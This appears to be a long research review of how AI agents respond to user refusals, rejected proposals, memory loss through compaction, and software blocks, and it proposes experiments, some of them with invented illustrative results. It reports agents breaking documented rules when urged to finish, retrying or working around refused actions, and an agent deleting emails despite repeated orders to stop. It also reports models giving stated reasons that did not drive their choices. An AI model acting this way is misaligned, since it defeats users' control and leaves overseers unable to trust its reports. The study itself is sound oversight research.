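Unlike a person's refusal, a search tool's report that it found nothing doesn't forbid anything, so the two newer Claude models were not disobeying when they used what they remembered. The experiment is more useful for what it shows about the wording and source of a message. When the search returned the useless matches, Haiku 4.5 admitted it didn't know the answer on 28% of questions. A bare code meaning "no result" raised this to 50%, the explanation to 57%, and an explanation that also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown" to 81%. A person who answers "no, and leave the files where they are" might get better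 results than one who answers only "no", though nobody has shown this for refusals.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered "unknown" on 17.3% of questions when the system prompt told them to do so if they had no supporting evidence, but on only about 6% when the tool's message contained a similar suggestion. A model that hardly reacts to a message from one source may therefore react to a similar message from another, so a test of human refusals should deliver each refusal the way a user's words would reach the model in practice.

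*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of nine models without added hints, agents looked for another route less often after software denied an action on policy grounds than after a technical fault. This suggests that agents distinguish being forbidden to do something from being unable to do it.

### Quiet users and questioning users

A user can also influence an agent without refusing anything. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) wrote three tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a documented rule, though it could always stop and report the problem instead. They varied whether the software urged the agent to keep going until the task was finished, and how a scripted user responded each time the agent completed a step.

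Three of the scripted users were quiet in the sense that they never asked about the agent's reasons. One gave no response, one replied "Okay, continue", and one told the agent that they trusted it to handle the job. The fourth asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, before letting it continue. These are the results for three open-weight models together:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent broke the rule |
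|---|---|
| No user, no added urging | 38.9% |
| No user, urged to finish | 68.8% |
| Quiet users, urged to finish | 53.7% |
| Questioning user, urged to finish | 41.7% |

When the user questioned the agent, the rate fell almost to where it had been without the urging. This user never mentioned the rule or said "no", and approved the next step once the agent replied, so being asked for a reason was apparently enough to change what some agents did.

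However, the comparison with quiet users depends heavily on one of them. The user who expressed trust had a rate of 65.3%, nearly as high as when the agent worked alone. The other two had a combined rate of about 48%, calculated from the published figures. This is only six percentage points above the questioning user's rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance with this many runs. The results are better evidence that telling an agent "I trust you, keep going" is risky than that silence is much worse than asking questions.

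Perhaps the question worked by making the agent write down its reasons, which then affected what it did next. The researchers tested something similar by telling agents to keep notes on what they were doing and what each decision was based on. With no user present, this lowered the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4% across three models. But the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote its notes in all 48 runs and still broke the rules in 54.2% of them, the same rate as without the instruction. This is what we would expect if that model's written reasons had little connection with its choices.

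The experiment is also relevant to the March case, where the model received the software's notice together with the programmer's "no". In the experiment, a few lines from the software telling the agent to finish raised violations by 30 percentage points, with the task and model unchanged. Repeated messages like these could plausibly weaken a human refusal too. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, because none of their users refused. Scripted replies also can't represent everything a real user might do.

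### Objections in everyday use

Users often object to what coding agents do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their work with these agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns, so they objected in some way in roughly half of all turns. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

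Most of these objections can't have been answers to the agent's questions, because even if users had said no to every question Claude Code asked, those refusals would make up at most about one objection in fifteen. So a "no" usually comes after the agent has acted. An agent that obeyed every answer to its permission questions could still ignore most of the objections it receives, and a test limited to those questions would miss this.

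Pushback is a much broader category than refusal, covering corrections, rejections of the agent's work and reports that something has failed. A user who writes that a test still fails probably wants the agent to do more, and is not forbidding anything. Interruptions are closer to a refusal, but the software stops the agent, so how the agent responds to the user's next message would be more informative.

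Agents show some sign of responding to pushback. Baumann and colleagues note that when agents overwrite their own code, it is typically because a user objected and told them to redo it. But they don't report how often agents did what the user asked after an objection, or how often they later repeated a choice the user had rejected. The developers in the study volunteered to share their sessions, and may be more careful or demanding than most users. Language models assigned the labels, and the researchers checked a smaller sample against human judgements.

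The published sessions include the users' messages and the agents' tool calls, so someone could pick out the cases where a user clearly forbade an action and look at what the agent did next. They would have to exclude cases where the software blocked the action, and look for other messages, such as a change of mode, that reached the model along with the "no".

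## Does a refusal carry over to later decisions?

Suppose a user says "no" to the question about the log files, and the agent leaves them alone. A month later, the user asks the same agent to tidy the folder again. A human assistant would probably remember the earlier answer, but a conversation doesn't retrain a language model, so the "no" affects the agent's later decision only if something carries it into the new conversation.

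### Four routes

The "no" can stay in the conversation, which the model processes again for each new reply. The user or the agent can save it in a memory file, which the software loads into later conversations. Someone can turn it into a rule that the software enforces. The developer can also use the conversation to train a later model.

| Route | How long the "no" lasts | What can erase or weaken it | What changes |
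|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Until the session ends | A summary that omits it, a new session, perhaps sheer length | The text the model reads |
| Memory file | Until someone edits or deletes it | Software that fails to load it, or a summary that omits it | The text the model reads, in every session that loads the file |
| Software rule | Until someone removes it | A change of settings, or an action the rule doesn't match | The software |
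| Training data | As long as people use the trained model, and perhaps its successors | Later training | The model |

Only training changes the model itself. If the agent leaves the logs alone a month later, we have to know whether the "no" influenced that decision through training or some other way before we can say that the agent learned anything.

No published study seems to have tested how a person's refusal affects an agent's decisions over time. The nearest evidence concerns proposals that a program rejected, standing rules, and corrections. Records suitable for such a study exist. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) sorts users' reactions in coding sessions into types, one of which includes refusing a tool call.

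### Summaries that leave out the rule

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the agent software replaces the older messages with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, blamed compaction when an agent called OpenClaw deleted her emails without permission in February 2026. She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. Fortune (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

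That is plausible, but it can't explain everything. A screenshot shows that Yue told the agent three times in about three minutes to stop, while it kept deleting. Those messages were new, so compaction is unlikely to have removed them. Perhaps the software didn't pass them to the model in time.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the effect of compaction directly. Seven models each received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then worked through a long series of harmless tasks, and finally got a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke it. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. Models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so compaction removed much but not all of the rule's effect.

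The difference came from whether the summary kept the rule. Agents never broke a rule that a summary had kept, but broke 38% of those that a summary had dropped. To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of runs. The model never broke the rule when Chen put it back into the same summary, or when the model read a long, unshortened history.

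Whether a model appears to obey a rule can depend on which model writes the summary it works from. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. As Chen cut the length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that included the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The main experiment used a tight limit, so its 30% figure may be too high for software that writes longer summaries.

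The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. Compaction had no effect on a rule in the system prompt, which the software left intact. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the same rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry. A "no" to a permission question is a user's message, so it has little protection. It may be even easier to lose than a written policy, because it makes sense only if the summary also keeps the question. A summary that reads "photographs sorted, old logs still in the folder" would be accurate, but an agent reading it might well mistake the logs for unfinished work.

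### Prohibitions that fade

A prohibition can also lose its effect while it is still in the conversation. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models read eight formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session, then asked for a report up to 25 turns in. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a rule against bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number in every report.

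Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist, but most of the evidence comes from the ban on bullet points, which models would normally use in a long report. By turn 25, Mistral's obedience to a ban on code blocks had also fallen, to 53%, but it still obeyed each of the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time. Qwen 3.5 often broke the requirement to end its reports with a set tag, obeying it in fewer than half of the sessions at every length. Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly every rule throughout. None of the rules concerned an action like deleting a file.

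One possible explanation is that each time a model writes the incident number, it adds another example to the conversation for later replies to copy, whereas avoiding a bullet point adds no example. Gamage could not separate this effect from that of the growing amount of text between the rules and the report. The explanation would matter for refusals because leaving the logs alone also adds nothing to the conversation, so an agent that obeys a "no" without mentioning it may have less and less to remind it of the refusal.

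### Proposing the same thing again

An agent usually asks permission for an action it was already likely to take. A "no" may stop that action without making the agent less likely to try it again. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) studied a similar problem in *Visible but Not Avoided*, using the open-weight models Gemma-4-26B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

Each model had to improve a second AI system that operates phone screens. It did so by choosing from a catalogue of 40 edits, most of them changes to that system's instructions. A program applied the chosen edit, scored the result on 60 test items, and kept the edit only if accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. The model then saw a history of recent edits, with their scores and whether the program had kept them, and chose again, up to 30 times. Because every edit has a name, the researchers could tell exactly when a model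 proposed a rejected one again. They measured

repeat rate = (choices of an edit shown as rejected) / (all valid choices when some, but not all, of the available edits were shown as rejected).

A repeat rate means little without a comparison, since a model that chooses at random will sometimes hit a rejected edit. The uniform-choice reference is the rate that such a model would have:

reference = (rejected edits shown) / (edits available).

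In the researchers' invented illustration, the history shows 8 of 40 available edits as rejected, so a random choice would repeat one with probability 8/40, or 0.20. A model that repeats them at a rate of 0.35 favours the rejected edits in spite of having seen them fail. To put this on one scale, the researchers subtract the log-odds of the reference from the log-odds of the repeat rate:

ln(0.35/0.65) − ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.77.

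A score of zero means the model chooses rejected edits as often as it would by chance, and a negative score means it chooses them less often.

The researchers first ran a static test, in which they showed each model a list of 8 or 16 rejected edits. Each list contained the model's favourite edit and others drawn at random. Gemma and Qwen never chose a rejected edit in 60 trials each, and Mistral chose one in 5 of 60. On their own, these results suggest that the models respect rejections.

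In their own runs, the same models chose rejected edits in 329 of 924 eligible steps. Averaged over the models and two wordings of the catalogue, the repeat rate was 0.32 higher than in the static test. The difference was 0.58 for Mistral and 0.19 each for Gemma and Qwen. Gemma and Qwen repeated rejected edits about as often as if they had chosen uniformly at random, while Mistral repeated them far more often, with a score of 3.11.

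The two settings differ mainly in which edits had failed. A model can easily pass over rejected edits that it was unlikely to choose anyway. In its own run, the rejected edits are ones it has already chosen, and it still tends to favour them. When the researchers erased the history from 120 situations that had come up in the runs, the models chose the rejected edits 51% of the time, compared with 30% when the history was in place. The history lowered the repeat rate by 57 percentage points for Gemma and 36 for Qwen, but raised it by 31 for Mistral.

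The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt in the same situations to test whether the wording of a rejection matters. A neutral list of the edits' names made little difference. Stating that the listed edits were already in use, or that the program had tried and rejected them, lowered the repeat rate by 0.16 compared with the neutral list, and the rate fell in all three models. Adding "Do not propose any of them" lowered it by a further 0.05, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The statement alone had already brought the rate down to 0.09, which left few repeats to prevent.

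When the models repeated a rejected edit, they usually justified it by citing a test item the system had got wrong and saying the edit would fix it. But for Gemma and Mistral, replacing those failed items with irrelevant text of about the same length hardly changed how often they repeated the edit, so the reason they gave, though plausible, apparently had little influence on their choice.

All these rejections came from a score, not a person. A score shows that an edit didn't help, but it doesn't forbid anything, and trying again doesn't annoy a user. Models may well defer more to a person's refusal. The models were also fairly small, and reasoning may greatly reduce repeats. In a comparison of two versions of another Qwen model, the one trained to reason at length had a repeat rate of 6%, compared with 38% for the other, though their training also differed in other ways.

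Even so, the gap between the static test and the runs matters for testing refusals, because an agent that obeys a ban on an action the researcher picked may still return to the action it had asked to take.

### What the agent said first

An agent's own earlier words also stay in the conversation and can affect what it does next. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. After the model recommended a supplier, a simulated employee replied, sometimes pushing it towards breaking the regulation and sometimes questioning a choice that already broke it.

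In one set of runs, the prompt also told the assistant to obey the law regardless of what users asked. When DeepSeek V3.2 had recommended a certified supplier without pressure to do otherwise, and the employee then reported that a manager wanted the cheapest option, it kept its recommendation only 25% of the time. When it had already resisted a similar claim about a manager in the first message, it kept its recommendation 95% of the time.

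A model could also stick with a decision that broke the rule. Kimi K2.5 corrected 62% of its own violations when the employee merely asked it to double-check, but only 20% when the employee had first mentioned a tight budget.

Okamoto and colleagues attribute both results to commitment, meaning that the more firmly the model takes a position in its first reply, the longer it keeps that position. The comparison has a weakness, because the 95% comes only from runs in which DeepSeek resisted the first push. Its reply in those runs probably contained an argument against doing what the manager wanted, and it could repeat that argument.

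Both explanations suggest that an agent that replies "Understood, I'll keep the logs" is more likely to keep them later in the session than one that moves on without comment, so it may not matter much which is right to someone who says no to an agent. Nobody has tested this with refusals. In these experiments, the regulation was in the system prompt from the start, and the employee often argued against it. Any such effect would also depend on text that compaction can remove.

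### From one session to the next

A new session normally starts without the old conversation. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, measured the effect of losing it. In 71 scenarios, a user corrected an agent's work on one company, for example by asking it to put "USD" next to amounts of money, and the researchers checked whether the agent applied the correction to a different company. The main model was Claude Opus 4.7.

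| What the agent had from the earlier session | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Memory systems designed to store facts | 12–15% |
| Excerpts from the old conversation | 55% |
| Corrections rewritten as rules | 95% |

The 10% comes from a few scenarios where the right behaviour was to carry nothing over. An agent with no memory does that automatically, so the 10% doesn't mean that some corrections survived.

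The type of memory made a large difference. Software can save "the user discussed old log files in May" without saving "don't delete this user's logs", but only the instruction is much use to an agent about to delete the logs. The best system used a language model to turn each correction into an instruction, then inserted it when it became relevant.

In a separate test on 54 of the scenarios, the researchers kept the whole earlier conversation in the agent's context, and compliance was 69%. This figure understates how well the agent followed people's corrections, because some scenarios required it to learn from its own failed tool calls instead, and it scored zero on those. Adding the rewritten rules raised overall compliance to 90%.

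Vahdat and Vaezipoor built both the winning system and the test, so the test probably favours their system. Most of the corrections were also about how to do a task, whereas a refusal forbids an action. But their explanation of why corrections are hard to store also applies to refusals. A "no" about the logs might cover only those files, all logs in that folder, or every future deletion. If the memory file states the refusal too narrowly, the agent will delete next month's logs, and if it states it too broadly, the agent will stop deleting files that nobody needs.

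Adding a reason to a rule didn't help in their tests and sometimes lowered compliance slightly. They suggest that a model given a reason may evaluate it and decide that the rule doesn't apply. So in a memory file, the rule "Never delete files from this folder" might work at least as well without an explanation.

### Rules in the software

A software rule is the most durable way for a single user to make a refusal last. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that compaction can remove a boundary stated in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", and recommends a deny rule for a lasting guarantee. The rule blocks the action in every permission mode, even if the refusal isn't in the model's context.

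However, the software applies the rule as written, which may not be what the user meant. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push", which upload code. If Claude puts an extra option between "git" and "push", the rule doesn't match. A user who refuses an upload means to refuse it however the command is written. It can therefore help to use a memory file as well as a rule. Claude Code's classifier reads the same instruction file as Claude, so a line such as "never force push" can affect both what the model attempts and what the software allows.

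A model does not necessarily learn from a block, even within a session. In the tests in *LEANGUARD* (2026), a small Qwen model made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions, so it often retried what the software had just denied. In Claude Code, a rule can also remove a tool from the model's view, and if the model then stops trying to use that tool, this is no evidence about the model.

### Refusals as training data

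Training on a refusal can change a model, but is unlikely to tailor it to the person who refused. Vahdat and Vaezipoor point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a model for all its users together, which makes it unsuitable for learning one person's preferences. If a developer trained a model on thousands of conversations like the one about the logs, the next model might get better at stopping after a "no", but it would be unlikely to learn that this particular user keeps old logs. It might also learn something unintended, such as asking for confirmation only when a "yes" is likely.

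Training can have effects that last beyond any one conversation. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as writing emails only in English, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The models often refuse to violate those norms even without a rule in the conversation, so leaving the rule out of a summary had less effect. However, developers deliberately train models to follow those norms, and nobody has shown that training on ordinary users' refusals has an equally lasting effect.

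## Which experiments would test the requests and the effect of refusals?

Two experiments could answer many of the questions that existing studies leave open. The first would vary how uncertain an agent is about a person's wishes and measure how often it asks for confirmation. The second would vary the person's answer and record what the agent does next. Nobody seems to have run either in full, so all the results given here for agents tidying folders are invented to show what different outcomes would mean.

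### Separating doubt from alarming words

In ordinary use, the situations that make an agent uncertain also tend to contain words like "delete" and "permanently", so the first experiment varies uncertainty and wording separately. An agent is tidying a folder and has reached the old log files. In half of the runs, the owner's to-do list, which the agent has read, includes a line that settles whether the files can go: "Old logs: finished with these." In the other half, an equally long line about something else replaces it. Within each group, half of the runs use the phrase "permanently delete old files" for the next step and half use "clear out old files". The agent's only command erases files permanently in every run. Pochampally's matched pairs changed one feature at a time, but crossing two features also shows whether the effect of one depends on the other.

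| Deciding fact | Wording | Tracking agent asks | Pattern-following agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Plain | 60% | 15% |
| Absent | Risky | 64% | 70% |
| Present | Plain | 10% | 13% |
| Present | Risky | 14% | 68% |

Leaving out the fact raises the tracking agent's rate by 50 percentage points and the pattern-following agent's by 2, averaged over the two wordings. Risky words raise the rates by 4 and 55 points, respectively. Someone who compared only the second and third rows, roughly the comparison that ordinary use provides, would see 64% against 10% for the tracking agent and 70% against 13% for the pattern-following agent, and could not tell the two agents apart.

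A real agent will probably show both effects to some degree. It might also ask mainly when the fact is missing and the wording is risky. That would be sensible if the wording indicated how bad a mistake would be, so the researcher has to make sure that it doesn't.

The deciding fact should also remove the agent's uncertainty without granting permission. The line "You can delete the old logs" would do both, and either could explain a drop in asking. The to-do list shows what the owner thinks without authorising anything. An agent that asks because the files belong to someone else might therefore ask in 90% of runs in all four rows, however certain it is. A third version of the line, "Old logs: keep for the March audit", also removes the uncertainty. An agent that asks because it is uncertain should then leave the files alone without asking.

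To check that the fact changes the agent's uncertainty and not just its text, the researcher also has to run each version again without the option of asking. The agent's choices might split 60 to 40 without the fact and 98 to 2 with it. If the split is the same with and without the fact, the experiment has not varied uncertainty, so the asking rates can't show whether uncertainty matters.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a similar sequence for quiz questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an added option not to answer. GPT-4o took that option 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would do so, and the effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any measured feature of the question's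 wording. When confidence was 0.1 lower, the model was about 12 percentage points more likely not to answer.

This is good evidence that a model's decision to hold back can follow its internal confidence. But the result may not carry over to an agent deciding whether to ask its user about log files, because holding back on a quiz doesn't interrupt anyone, and the prompt had told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry.

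### Asking the agent why it asked

The two-by-two design tests the agent's question but not the reason it gives for asking. To test the reason, the researcher copies the session just after the agent asks about the logs and asks the copy, "Why did you ask?", so that the reply can't influence the original. If the copy says, for example, that the logs may be the only record of last week's website crash, the researcher adds a complete crash report to the folder and reruns the task from the start many times. If that was the real reason, the agent should now ask much less often.

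*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal version of this test for chains of thought. The researcher changes the factors the model called decisive and checks whether the model behaves on the new prompt as its reasoning implied it would.

One objection is that almost any edit can change what a model does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can be enough, and concludes that such tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. That seems too strong, because the researcher can compare the edit with an irrelevant one of the same size, such as adding a report about the office printer:

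effect of the stated reason = P(asks | irrelevant edit) − P(asks | stated cause removed).

If the agent asks in 78% of runs after the printer report and 20% after the crash report, its stated reason raised the rate of asking by 58 percentage points. If the second figure is 74%, the reason made little difference, but it may still have been real, because an instruction to ask before every deletion would keep the agent asking even if its doubts were gone. The researcher therefore also has to test removing the instruction, both alone and together with the stated cause. If the agent stops asking only when both are removed, either one was enough to make it ask, and its explanation was true but incomplete.

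Experiments also need to change things the agent did not mention. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions a change to the input exactly when that change altered the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a driving dilemma. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The principle still applied in the second case, so a test that changed only what the model had mentioned would not have shown that the victims' sex affected its choice.

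Mayne and colleagues' 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on NSG, which measures how much explanations help a predictor. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. A similar comparison would be useful here, with a second model reading the session and guessing why the agent asked about the logs. If removing the guessed cause stopped the question as often as removing the stated one, the researcher would have learned from the agent's reply only what an observer could have worked out.

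The agent could also propose the edit itself, if asked what would have to be different for it not to request confirmation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would change their own classification of it, then gave them the edited text to classify. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Telling models to identify the key evidence before editing made their edits look more like those people would choose, but less likely to change the models' answers. Pressing an agent for a careful, well-structured reason may therefore make its reply more convincing but less faithful.

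### Reading and changing activations

An agent may react to an added line itself rather than to any change in its uncertainty, so researchers with access to the model's activations can change those instead of the text, as in concept injection.

Experimenters first need to find where the model represents its uncertainty. They could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether the agent's choices will split on a given folder. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones in three small models, with over 90% accuracy. But many of the clear questions were ambiguous ones with a detail added, such as a date or place, so a probe could do well by detecting the extra detail. Accuracy levelled off before the fifth layer, which would fit this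 explanation because activations in early layers are still close to the words themselves.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is in the activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that only the probe used changed the probe's readings but not the model's behaviour.

The next step is to steer the agent by shifting its activations along a direction associated with uncertainty, and count how often it asks. Zhang and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions that it had always answered directly. It then stopped answering 63% of the questions in one collection and 93% in another. These figures include both requests for clarification and cases where the model declined to answer, so they don't show how often it asked for clarification.

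When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B hardest towards low confidence, it chose not to answer 66.5% of questions, compared with 7.0% when they steered it hardest towards high confidence. The effect is large, but the way they found the steering direction makes it hard to interpret. They contrasted cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer over not answering with cases where that preference was weak. This direction must partly represent the inclination not to answer, so steering along it could change how often the model answers even if confidence plays no part. In a further analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measure that shift partly by the probability of not answering, which is almost the same as the outcome.

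For the agent in the folder, researchers could avoid this problem by finding the direction in runs where the agent cannot ask. They would then apply it in normal runs and compare its effect with those of random directions of the same size and of a direction that distinguishes "permanently delete" from "clear out". If only the first direction makes the agent ask, and the agent asks about the logs rather than another file, uncertainty becomes the most likely explanation.

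A successful push might still not recreate the model's natural uncertainty. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested steering on two simple language tasks. The pushes that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that normally occurs in the model's activations, while pushes of the natural size did very little. Kumaran and colleagues used pushes between 1.5% and 6% of the activations' overall size, but those percentages don't show how large the pushes were relative to the natural difference between a confident and an unconfident model.

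Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained models to track a changing state by writing it down at each step, then altered the activations representing that state. The model correctly applied the next step to the altered state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another. Random changes produced this result only about 2% of the time. The model was therefore using the new value in its later calculations, not just being pushed into writing a different answer.

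Researchers could run an equivalent check on the agent by steering it towards uncertainty and then supplying the deciding fact. If the steering created doubt about the logs, the agent should mostly stop asking once it reads that the owner has finished with them. If the steering only made the agent more likely to write questions, it will ask anyway. Researchers could also remove the activity along the steering direction from runs where the fact is missing. If the agent then stops asking, its questions normally depend on that activity, which is closer to what we want to know than whether steering can produce a question.

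These methods can't prove that "uncertainty" is the right name for the direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) studies why a model's outputs may not determine a unique steering direction, so a direction that works may be one of several with different meanings. The methods also require access to activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models.

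### Copying the session and changing the answer

The second experiment begins when an agent asks permission in the middle of a task. The researcher saves everything at that moment, including the conversation, the files and the state of any running programs, then makes many copies and gives each a randomly chosen reply. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses the same principle to study search agents. It replays a recorded session up to one step and changes only what comes next, so everything earlier is identical.

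| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Yes | "Yes, delete them." |
| Bare no | "No." |
| No with a reason | "No, I need them for an audit." |
| Neutral | "I've seen your question and will look at it later." |
| Technical failure | "The log folder is temporarily locked." |

Researchers should compare "no" mainly with the neutral reply, because comparing it with "yes" would combine the effects of refusing and approving. The technical failure shows what the agent does when it can't delete the files but nobody has forbidden it. The lock should clear after one step, so that the agent has the same later opportunities in every group. Researchers should also use the same fault throughout, because agents persist much more against some obstacles than others. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents averaged 10.5 denied attempts in runs where they hit a block on network access, compared with 1.4 in runs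 where they hit a block on special privileges.

These experiments have to run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the computer where mistakes do no harm, with no software enforcing the "no". The researcher also has to remove any other messages that agent software sends with a refusal. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the classifier in that mode blocks an action, the software sends Claude an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. The software stops the model after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. An agent that backs down after receiving this instruction may be obeying it rather than the refusal itself. A researcher could test the instruction's effect separately by adding it to some of the "no" replies.

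### What to count

The researcher records attempts at five points:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Same action next | Deletes the logs in the next few steps |
| Same action later | Deletes them after sorting 200 photographs |
| Similar action | Deletes old logs from a second folder |
| Unrelated action | Compresses large photographs |
| New session | Deletes the logs when asked to tidy an identical folder a week later |

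The definition of an attempt has to cover any command that would destroy the logs, such as one that overwrites them with an empty file. Counting only identical commands would miss cases where a model retries a refused action in another form. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists whether models do this as an open question.

The researcher should also record whether the agent asks again. After one programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, apparently by working around the refusals. A refusal might therefore make an agent ask less often without limiting what it does, which is probably worse than having no effect.

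For each kind of action, the effect of a refusal is

E = P(attempt | neutral reply) − P(attempt | "no").

Like the reference rate for repeated edits, the neutral group shows what to expect if the refusal has no influence. To find out whether an agent has become more careful about deleting logs or more timid in general, one compares two of these effects:

specificity = E(similar actions) − E(unrelated actions).

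Suppose the agent tries to delete logs from the second folder in 30% of runs after a neutral reply and 18% after a "no", so E is 12 points. If it tries to compress photographs in 30% of runs after a neutral reply and 28% after a "no", E for unrelated actions is 2 points, and the specificity is 12 − 2 = 10 points.

The new session is a check on the experiment. If the agent has no memory file and the folder is identical, nothing can carry the refusal over, so the groups should differ only by chance. A larger difference would mean that information had passed between sessions. If the agent has a memory file, such a difference shows that the file carried the refusal over.

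A refusal can affect a later action directly or through what the agent wrote in between, such as "Understood, I'll keep the logs." To separate these effects, the researcher could replace the agent's reply with the same bland sentence in every copy of the session. Any effect that remains doesn't depend on the agent's own reply. Mahale (2026) analyses this method in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* and warns that it can create sessions the agent would rarely have produced. An agent that nearly always acknowledges a refusal may behave oddly when the transcript shows that it didn't.

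### How many runs

Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To detect a fall from 30% to 18%, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.148) / 0.0144 ≈ 195,

or about 200. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

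This assumes that every run is independent. But researchers would run each scenario several times, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that treating such repeats as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four runs and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 375 runs. That requires 94 scenarios, each run four times with each of the five replies, or 1,880 runs in all.

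This estimate is cautious if every scenario appears in all five groups, because comparing replies within a scenario removes much of the variation between scenarios. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons. Specificity is harder to measure because it combines four rates, so detecting the 10-point specificity in the example would take about 600 independent runs for each kind of action in each group.

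A test that finds no difference may have missed a real one. With 200 independent runs per group and rates near 30%, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points in either direction, so a real difference of 8 points could be measured as zero. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 650 runs per group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance how small an effect must be to count as none. It also compares two samples from the same model, which should not differ, and includes changes known to have an effect, which the test should detect. For refusals, the researcher could split the neutral group in two and check that the halves don't differ. The researcher could also add an explicit rule against deletion, which agents usually obey, and check that the test detects its effect.

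Researchers can't measure the effect from a single pair of copies, because two copies given the same reply can behave differently by chance. Reusing the same random numbers in both copies doesn't solve this. Mahale constructs a four-step example in which one step strongly influences the result, but in about one run in ten, its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel exactly. A researcher who looked only at such a run would wrongly conclude that the step did nothing.

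### Reading the results

The following table shows how often five imaginary agents attempt each action after a neutral reply and after a bare "no".

| Agent | Same action later | Similar actions | Unrelated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 58% | 30% → 29% | 30% → 30% |
| B | 60% → 5% | 30% → 29% | 30% → 30% |
| C | 60% → 5% | 30% → 18% | 30% → 28% |
| D | 60% → 5% | 30% → 18% | 30% → 18% |
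| E | 3% → 2% | 2% → 2% | 30% → 30% |

Agent A ignores refusals, so its questions have almost no decision value. But it may still have been uncertain when it asked.

Agent B obeys but applies the refusal only to the files it asked about. Whether that is a fault depends on what the person meant. Agent C also becomes less likely to delete other logs, as we would expect if it took the refusal as information about the person's wishes. That change in behavior would not show that the model itself had changed, because the "no" is still in the conversation. Agent D becomes less likely to take similar actions by just as much as C, but its specificity is zero because it has become more cautious about everything. Someone who measured only deletions would mistake it for C.

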